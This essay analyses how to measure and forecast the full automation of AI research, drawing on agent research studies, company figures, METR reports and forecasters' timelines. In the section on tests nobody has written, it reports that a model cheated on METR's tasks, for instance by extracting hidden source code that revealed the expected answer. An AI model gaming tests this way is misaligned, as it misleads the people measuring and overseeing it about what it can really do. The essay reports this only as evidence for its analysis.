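In all these cases, other people could take over the work. German universities could hire new scientists, coauthors found other collaborators, and outsiders moved into the subfields of star scientists who had died. Even SlowCorp still has 800 people. When a company loses its entire technical staff, only AI systems can take over, and the historical studies provide no evidence of how well they would do.

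The effect of losing some of the staff is also a poor guide to the effect of losing all of them. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of human labour, losing a tenth of the staff slows progress by 5%, losing half slows it by 29%, and losing everyone stops it. A forecaster who extrapolated in proportion from the 5% figure would expect the loss of everyone to slow progress by only about half.

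Now suppose agents can do the same work as people, so that progress varies with the square root of combined human and AI labour. The table compares three companies with the same number of people.

| Labour the agents supply, relative to the full human staff | Loss if a tenth of the people leave | Loss if half leave | Loss if all leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 29% | 100% |
| A tenth as much | 5% | 26% | 70% |
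| As much | 3% | 13% | 29% |

If a tenth of the research staff leave, the first company loses 5.1% of its pace and the second loses 4.7%. Nobody could detect this difference in a company that releases a few models a year. But if everyone leaves, research stops at the first company and continues at 30% of its former pace at the second. The third company is easier to distinguish from the other two, but only if we already know that the square-root formula is correct. A small loss of pace might also mean that chips limit progress, or that the company had hired more people than it could use.

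The result also depends on who leaves. If twenty people can repair a company's computing cluster, the company could lose nineteen of them and get by with some delays. Losing the twentieth could stop all its experiments if no agent could do the repairs. A company that loses a tenth of its staff at random will usually keep somebody who can do each task, so the loss will reveal little about the tasks agents can't do.

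Losing some of the staff can have the opposite effect from losing all of them. In the earlier example, the company's agents spend two days in every ten waiting for 200 reviewers, and research would speed up by 25% if the company fired them all. If it fires only half of them, approval takes four days instead of two, and research slows by 17%. Someone who saw only the first round of dismissals would wrongly conclude that the company needed its reviewers to keep up its pace.

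A company could learn more by removing everyone from one small project than by removing a few people from every project. Agents would have to take that project from the first idea to the final result without help from anyone else in the company. Unlike in any of the historical losses, no person would be left to take over the work. The company would still not learn how the agents would manage without the rest of the staff, who maintain the tools and supply ideas from other projects.

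## What AI systems achieve with people taken out of the work

In two studies from the summer of 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on their own for days on a whole research project. Their methods beat the proposals of experienced researchers on problems that came with a score, but experts rejected the two papers they wrote on problems without one. People still chose the problems in both studies, so neither measures how fast a company would progress without its technical staff. But they give some idea of which parts of research agents can already do alone.

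### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had to find questions whose answers the agents could not look up. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for.

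Each paper's researchers wrote out the question without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension. It had full web access, rented processors for experiments, and $3,000 for its own running costs. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the detector paper got a 1.

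The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People gave no help with the science. They stepped in three times, to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline and to ask for a more readable draft.

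The agents were much worse at deciding what to test and when to change course. Both graders thought the first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and dropped the hypotheses when the results were weak. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then used the remaining days to argue that no such detector could exist. A separate AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

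Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, to check whether the first setup had held the agents back. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing the best one properly. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial ones. Neither agent made a new contribution.

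Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach after months of working on their own answers. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, as they point out. I doubt that good papers would have scored 1 and 2 for any of these reasons, especially since the agents' own reviewer also kept rejecting them. The requirement to submit a paper may have mattered more. A person whose ideas had all failed could have said so, but the agents didn't have that option, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its sweeping negative claim.

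### Ten problems with a score

The successful agents had a much narrower job. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as lying or agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each one, agents had to find a training method that reduced the behaviour in a small model without making the model less capable.

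Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of the literature and the results so far, proposed a method, wrote the code and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result where all five agents could see it. For each benchmark the score was

(trained model's result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

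so a method that raised a model from 60% to 80% had closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get zero, which forced the agents to look for improvements that worked on all the tests.

The agents succeeded on all ten problems. The leading methods also improved the models' results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early trial on a much more powerful model, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 training examples, they brought its scores on the ten behaviours close to those of the released model.

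Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no difference in the results.

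This is only limited evidence that agents can choose research directions without people, because Chen and colleagues had already chosen the ten behaviours, selected the benchmarks and written the rules. The agents only had to find a direction that raised a given number, and they learned within the hour whether it had.

The human competition was also weaker than in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which compared the agents' papers with months of work. An agent that beats a proposal written in one day may still be far behind a finished project. The weaker competition explains some of the difference between the two outcomes, but not why the detector agent gave up on its best ideas in the first fourteen hours.

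### When nobody has written the test

AI systems have improved quickly at research tasks with a known answer. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. The published paper supplies the question, the method and the answer, none of which is available to someone choosing a research direction.

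An agent can make up for poor judgement by trying 150 methods and keeping the one that scores best. Chen and colleagues found that agents which explored a wider range of ideas did no better, and that scores kept rising while the range narrowed slightly. Trying many methods works when each trial takes half an hour. If each trial were a three-month training run, 150 of them in a row would take more than 37 years. A company can run only a few trials of that size, so somebody has to pick good ones before seeing any results.

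Designing tests is also part of research. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had plausible hypotheses but tested them badly. When Chen and colleagues let their agents work towards a single benchmark instead of several, the improvements did not carry over to other tests. Much of those agents' success therefore depended on people choosing a varied set of tests in advance.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, whose results are hard to check, and that agents could make serious errors on them that neither people nor other agents notice. The same could happen in capabilities research. A company without people might spend months building on a false result, and its rate of progress would look good until the next large training run gave disappointing results.

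Agents can also learn to cheat on a test that people have written. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counts it as success. METR considers neither number reliable. Chen and colleagues had another copy of Claude check the code against rules that people had written, and found cheating in only 2.4% of 1,601 runs.

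METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not "enable fully automated AI R&D". It had not tried removing people from any research. It based the conclusion on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the text before publication, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions. The judgement is plausible, but it is little help in estimating the human-removal loss, h, because by Cotra's threshold a company falls short of full automation whether h is 30% or 100%.

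Neither study establishes how much of an AI company's progress comes from work with a ready-made score, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If most of that development consists of raising scores on existing tests, agents like those of Chen and colleagues could keep a company progressing for a while after the staff had left, and h might be low at first. Once the agents had exhausted those tests, or learned to cheat on them, they would have to write new ones, and h would rise if they did it badly.

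### Greenblatt's case for transfer

Greenblatt expects agents to get past this limit. He argues for this in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, where Dwarkesh Patel presses him on the point.

Greenblatt notes that companies can train agents on small, scored AI research tasks. An agent might get eight chips and have to train a model the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model, as well as it can. Other tasks could involve image generators or small adjustments to a larger model. A company could also plant a subtle bug in a training program and reward the agent for finding it. Greenblatt expects agents that practise on a great many of these tasks to become good at the research companies need, and predicts that the transfer will be "pretty good, but not amazing".

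One of his reasons is that AI research gives more feedback than mathematics. A mathematician often can't tell how close she is to a proof, whereas a researcher who wants to halve the time needed to train a model can see when she is halfway there. Improvements also tend to add up without interfering with one another, so agents can make progress in many small steps.

Patel objects that AI systems have found impressive specific results in mathematics, such as counterexamples to conjectures, but nothing like the invention of group theory. He compares that invention to the discovery of scaling laws, the rules by which language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Somebody had to think of looking for such rules, and it took a long series of experiments to show they were useful. Greenblatt replies that small new ideas in mathematics and great ones lie on a continuum, and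 that AI systems are moving along it. He also considers AI research a shallow field, because its most important ideas, including scaling laws, are easy to explain once someone has had them. He thinks agents lack a feeling for which experiments will work and how to set them up, but that they can learn this through practice.

He also points out that models have become much better at writing essays and at other work that is hard to score, even though companies find it easier to train them on mathematics and code. He says it is hard to name a mental task at which models haven't improved a good deal since GPT-4.

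Greenblatt worries most about decisions on the largest experiments, because a company can run only a few and so can't give an agent much practice. Companies could reduce the problem by training smaller models more often. He thinks they already do this to some extent, which would help explain why the price of a million words or word fragments from the best models has risen only from about $30 for GPT-4 to about $50 for Claude Mythos. Patel suspects that working out why a large run went wrong depends on the taste of very few people. Greenblatt answers that bugs, at least, are among the easier things to train agents to find, since most also show up in small experiments.

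The rejected papers do little to weaken Greenblatt's view, because he already says that current models do AI research about as well as mediocre human researchers and that mediocre research isn't worth much. His claim is about what more training will do. But the papers do count against the idea that transfer has already happened, because the same model did so well when it had a score. Giving later models new unpublished questions would test his claim. Kirgis and colleagues plan to do this with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If models with more practice on scored tasks start to earn acceptances, Greenblatt is probably right, but Patel's doubts will look much stronger if those models write cleaner code and still abandon their best ideas on the first day.

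### Code, prompts and interventions

AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI systems do. Unlike the two studies' results, these figures come from real work at the frontier, but people were present throughout that work.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. The Decoder explains that reports of more than 90% come from an estimate that also includes scripts. Suppose an engineer makes a one-sentence request for a change, Claude writes 500 lines, the engineer notices that they rest on a wrong assumption, and Claude rewrites them. Claude has then written all of the code, but without the engineer there would have been no request and no correction. A company could therefore have Claude write 100% of its code and still have an h of 100%.

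Even the uplift may be modest. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code that isn't worth much. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. A speedup of less than twofold would put the AI-removal loss, a, below 50%. To estimate h, we would need the share of useful changes that agents thought of, wrote and checked without anyone asking for them or correcting them.

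Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to this. It rates research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, tests a solution and puts it into use with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as Claude leading the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

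Every task at AL4 still begins with an instruction from a person. If Claude led all of Anthropic's research and nobody was left to give instructions, the work could stop once the agents finished their current tasks. But the absence of work at AL5 doesn't prove that h is 100%. A company that employs researchers has little reason to let agents choose their own projects, and may forbid it for safety reasons even if the agents could do it well. Anthropic could learn more by having one group of agents write instructions for another and comparing the results with those from human instructions. If the results were nearly as good, including in the areas where AI now does worst, h would be well below 100%.

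OpenAI's figures are about individual tasks. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It does not yet claim to have a system that can set its own research questions, which Fortune (2026) describes as the company's next goal. Researchers also chose the agents' four-to-eight-hour tasks, and by OpenAI's count, over half of the successes on those tasks involved human help. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

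An intervention isn't always necessary. Suppose agents complete 70 of 100 tasks, 40 of them after a researcher intervenes. If every intervention was essential, the agents would have completed only 30 tasks alone. If the interventions only saved time, the agents might have completed all 70. OpenAI could narrow this range by withholding help on a random sample of tasks.

Even if agents succeeded at most tasks without help, h could still be high. If a project consists of ten tasks in a row and agents complete each with a probability of 70%, they will finish the project less than 3% of the time, unless they notice their failures and try again. They would also have to decide which ten tasks to do. For h to be well below 100%, agents would have to finish whole projects that are worth doing.

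The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI reports that success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, so the two claims may concern different tasks. A flat trend would be a reason to doubt that h is falling quickly, but it would not show how high h is, because a success rate can stay the same while people give more or less help with each success. A rise in the share of tasks that agents complete without help would be better evidence that h was falling.

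### Agents that wait for people

In an October 2026 study of its own workforce, Anthropic found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, as Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports. The effect of removing the people depends on what the agents are waiting for. If they only need someone to approve what they were going to do anyway, removing the people could let them work up to five times as many hours. But if they need a decision they can't make well themselves, they would either stop at the first question or carry on with a bad guess. Some of the waiting time may also just come from sessions that people left open while they did something else.

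People seem to spend little time approving individual actions. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors check every action before it happens, and a second system reviews the work afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people. When agents wait for people, it is therefore more likely to be for instructions and feedback. Anthropic could test how much these matter by answering a random sample of the agents' questions with "use your own judgement" and comparing the results with those from questions answered as usual.

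### Twice as fast, with people still there

The newest evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In its November report, METR concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and that METR attributes roughly 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

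These figures allow a rough estimate of *a*. If the earlier pace is 1 and AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, the company's pace without AI would be 1.18, so *a* is about 38%. Over METR's interval for the acceleration, *a* would range from 27% to 51%. The true value is probably somewhat higher, because the earlier pace already included some help from AI. METR also warns that its index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate how much the models have improved.

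On the central estimate, Anthropic would have reached parity only if its agents alone could progress at more than 1.18, or 62% of the company's present pace. That seems very unlikely. METR found that researchers use the models mainly as assistants, and that progress does not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR's view by saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). AI may still make less important contributions on its own, so h may already be slightly below 100%.

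Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates of how much AI helps them. In informal polls in October, some said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Such answers are weak evidence even about the value of a. METR's (2026) May review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people answer such questions inaccurately. An engineer who finishes her code in a twelfth of the time may spend the rest of the day waiting for an experiment. Her answer also doesn't measure what the model would have done without her.

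METR saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon become more important, but outsiders can't judge how strong those signs are. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster.

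## Forecasts that use the measure, and whether they can be settled

In her Planned Obsolescence predictions for 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that the leading AI company would meet her 25% threshold by the end of the year. She thought at the time that firing the research staff would nearly stop progress, so the human-removal loss, h, would have to fall from nearly 100% to under 25% within twelve months. She also gave a 5% chance that a much more powerful system, able to outdo the world's leading expert in any field, would exist by the same date. The main way she expected this could happen was if AI research were automated in mid-2026.

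Cotra's later Planned Obsolescence post covers a longer period. She thought AI research was already very close to adequacy, and she wouldn't have been "totally shocked" to learn that it had already got there. She expected adequacy within the next couple of years and parity a couple of years after that. She expected supremacy within another year, because at parity the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Counting from 2026, this puts the three milestones at about 2028, 2030 and 2031.

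### Other forecasters' dates

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts for the Automated Coder (AC). At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, Kokotajlo reported new medians of mid-2028 for himself and mid-2030 for Lifland. Both had concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also thought an AC must be able to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate, but he was impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower this to one year.

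In a later update, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and added a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, who gives a 60% chance of an AC by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group also decided that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a forecast that did not come true because a government slowed the field down would not count as wrong.

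In the April 2026 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%. This was about twice his earlier figure, after AI systems surprised him by completing software projects that would take people months or years, as long as the results were easy to check. By the summer, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031. An outside summary of the April post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, lists his probabilities for parity as 7% by the end of 2026, 19% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2028. These figures need some caution, because the same summary makes the AC more likely than parity in each of those years but gives it a later median.

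Kwa's model for METR measures automation by the share of AI research tasks automated, not by how much research would slow without humans. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact year. But he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

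| Forecaster and milestone | Who or what the test removes | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, full automation | The leading company's technical staff | Progress slows by less than 25% | 10% by 31 December 2026 |
| Cotra, adequacy | Everyone doing AI R&D | Progress doesn't stop entirely | About 2028 |
| Cotra, parity | Either all the people or all the AI systems | Losing the AI systems costs more | About 2030 |
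| Cotra, supremacy | Everyone doing AI R&D | Progress speeds up | About 2031 |
| Kokotajlo, AC | Either the software engineers or AI for coding | The company would rather lose the engineers | Median mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland, AC | As for Kokotajlo | As for Kokotajlo | Median mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Halstead, AC | As for Kokotajlo | As for Kokotajlo | 60% by January 2030 |
| Greenblatt, full automation | The leading company's technical people | Progress slows by about 5% | Median about 2030 or 2031 |
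| Kwa, 99% automation | Nobody | AI systems can do 99% of the tasks | Median 2032 |

### Different definitions and different beliefs

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the AC in the same words, yet in April their medians were two years apart. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland investigated the gap by changing one setting of Kokotajlo's model at a time. Letting time horizons double every 4.5 months instead of every 4 moved the forecast AC date from June to October 2028. Also raising the time horizon that an AC needs, from Kokotajlo's one year to Lifland's 125 years, moved it to December 2029. The speed of progress therefore accounted for only four of the eighteen months, and the rest came from a disagreement about what would satisfy the definition, including how reliable the coder must be and how to count the length of a task that many people share.

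Cotra's claim that a change of definition can double or triple a median forecast fits her own dates for adequacy and supremacy. She puts adequacy about two years away and supremacy about five, which is two and a half times as long. The claim fails for parity and her 25% threshold, because she can't give them separate dates. Because the claim is about ratios, it applies most to events that are close. Two extra years double a wait of two years but add only a tenth to a wait of twenty.

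Kwa's model allows a cleaner test because we can change the threshold while keeping every other assumption fixed. Suppose AI systems could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, the middle of his range. In the model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency initially grows fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. With the middle value for how quickly this growth turns into automation, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks rises nearly 2.5-fold a year. The ratio starts at 0.6 and must reach 9 for 90% automation, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. If it keeps rising at that rate, this takes 3.0, 5.7 and 8.2 years. Moving the threshold from 90% to 99% therefore nearly doubles the time, and moving it to 99.9% nearly triples it. In this model, the company would still need its people at all three thresholds.

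Forecasters' beliefs can affect their dates even more than their definitions do. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's original model, changing one assumption, whether the growth of time horizons speeds up, could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. His deliberately conservative assumptions probably also explain why his own date is later than Cotra's date for parity, even though people would still be indispensable at his threshold.

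The difference between two median dates can also be a misleading estimate of the wait between milestones. Greenblatt's median for AI that beats people at every job is about 2033, two or three years after his median for automated research. But if he saw AI systems fully automate research, he would expect the later milestone within about a year. Both can be true. Suppose automated research arrives in 2028, 2031 or 2040 with equal probability, and the next milestone follows one year later with 60% probability and ten years later otherwise. The median wait is then one year, but the median dates are 2031 and 2038, because the long waits push the second date back. For planning the time between the two milestones, the estimated wait is more useful than the difference between the dates.

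### Why adequacy could pass unseen

Cotra doubts that any company would test for adequacy, since one that did would have to give up nearly all its progress during the test. Even then, agents working at 1% of the normal pace would raise its benchmark scores too slowly for anyone to notice. An improvement in training that agents had proposed, tested and confirmed without help would be better evidence. A few such cases would be enough, provided the agents weren't just finishing ideas that people had left behind.

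Parity would have larger effects, but outsiders can't see a company's internal progress or who produced it. They can estimate its headcount, and Chan and colleagues suggest using public sources such as LinkedIn. But Chan and colleagues also expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because agents make each person more productive while still depending on people for tasks such as setting research direction. A company might therefore keep hiring until shortly before it could manage without its researchers. It might also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a lack of funding.

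The AC is no easier to observe, since no company faces the choice that defines it. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that imagining the two outcomes wouldn't settle a dispute either, because the company would suffer badly and fall behind whichever it chose. The reader added that by the time the company could lay off its engineers without much harm, it would be well past the milestone. One of the forecasters replied by acknowledging these weaknesses and asking for a better idea, because all the alternatives the group had considered seemed worse.

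Another reader suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with what it pays its software engineers. The CES formula gives this some theoretical support, because a company at parity would spend equal amounts on agents and people if it divided its budget efficiently. If the company divided its budget inefficiently, the comparison would be misleading.

### What could decide Cotra's forecast

A published number is enough to settle Cotra's forecasts about benchmark scores and revenue, but she named no procedure for settling the 25% threshold. For some other predictions that would be expensive to test, she planned to rely on friends who understand current AI systems well. One reader of her Planned Obsolescence predictions offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but the two of them would have to agree on a judge before they could bet on this threshold.

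A panel of judges could settle the question if h was far from 25%. The judges would need access to a leading company's records, as METR had at Anthropic, and they would have to agree on the period, whether the staff get notice and whether new chips count. For 2026, the evidence clearly supports "no". Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI still work mainly under human direction, and they are very unlikely to be able to keep up three-quarters of either company's pace alone. Judging would be much harder in a year when reasonable estimates of h ranged from 15% to 40%.

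Longer time horizons wouldn't change that conclusion. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and within weeks she had published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In May, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reported that the longest horizon was already about 12 hours and that Cotra no longer thought 100 hours unreasonable. But the horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Greenblatt estimated in April that, compared with METR's own tasks, the horizon was about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks and a third to a half as long on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. A commenter on the Redwood Research post doubted that the long horizons were real, because a large team could finish such projects in small steps even if each person worked for only a few days. If so, long horizons are weak evidence about work that nobody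 can divide up in advance.

Automating research might produce a sudden leap in AI that shows it has happened, but perhaps not by the deadline. Cotra gave 10% to full automation and 5% to an AI system better than every expert, which implies at most an even chance that such a system would exist by the end of the year if research had been automated. A company could meet her threshold for automation in December and see no leap until well into 2027.

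If the answer is "no", we will learn little about how good the forecast was, because "no" is the likely result whether the chance was 10% or 1%. To tell a forecaster who said 10% from one who said 1%, we would need many similar forecasts, each with a clear result.

### Trials that stop short of firing everyone

Chan and colleagues propose the closest substitute for the full experiment. Teams of people, teams of AI systems and mixed teams would attempt the same AI R&D tasks, which would give the three rates that define h and the AI-removal loss, a. A company could do the same with real work by randomly choosing which projects lose their people.

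Such a trial could detect a large loss with few projects, but would need many more to detect a small one. Suppose projects vary so much in value that the standard deviation equals the average. By the usual statistical standards, the company would need about 20 projects in each group to detect a loss of 90%, but about 250 to detect a loss of 25%, which is more comparable projects than most companies could spare.

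The trial would also miss part of the loss, because the agents could still rely on the staff of other projects. If people chose the projects, the trial wouldn't test whether agents can choose research directions. The results would depend on which researchers the agents were compared with, because agents that beat average researchers might lose to the company's best.

Alternatively, a company could ban all human intervention for a fixed period. In a two-week trial, the agents might get by on plans people had already made, which would make h look too low. The company could repeat the trial for two months and then six months to see whether the loss grew as the plans ran out. It would have to keep a few people with the power to stop dangerous work. They would need to avoid giving advice, though even a refusal would give the agents some information.

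Greenblatt's experience suggests that small amounts of help may matter a lot. He reports in the Redwood Research post that he spent one or two hours writing guidance for agents on two large software projects, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He still had to remind them which measures mattered and tell them to keep going. He expected large returns from a person spending 15 minutes on tips every day or so. On an AI R&D task, his agents made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week, mostly because they were poor at finding and choosing ideas. A trial could compare no help, 15 minutes a day and normal access. If the agents did nearly as well with 15 minutes as with normal access, but badly with no help, h would be high even though the company needed very little of its researchers' time.

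Staff surveys are much cheaper. Chan and colleagues suggest asking, among other things, how many hours AI tools save and whether the tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Most of their questions concern a rather than h. A company could also ask researchers how much of their project would get done if they left for six months with agents in charge, and then test some of the answers. Without such tests, surveys can be badly wrong, because people may overrate new tools and may leave out tasks they no longer think of as part of their job.

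Errors of this kind can move a forecast by years. In its later update, the AI Futures Project describes a simple forecasting method based on coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives software engineers. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expects an AC when uplift reaches 20, which would take about 21 months. An Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the wait would be 44 months. Changing the definition of an AC matters far less here, since raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

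Most of the other measures that Chan and colleagues propose rely on records a company could keep anyway. Software could track how researchers spend their time. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of that time, so the records would show where the company still relies on people, but not how badly agents would do those tasks. Measuring how much less compute a model needs each year to reach a fixed score would track progress without identifying who was responsible. The share of research spending that goes to compute may rise because agents are replacing people or because chips have become more expensive. A list of what agents may do without approval might be the same at a cautious company with excellent agents as at a company with poor ones.

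Companies may also prefer to keep trial results private. A result could undermine a company's marketing of its agents if mixed teams did far better than AI systems alone, or alarm people about unemployment or uncontrollable progress if AI systems alone did better. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share sensitive measures only with outside auditors or governments. The auditors could then judge whether a company had met Cotra's threshold, but other forecasters would have to trust their judgment.
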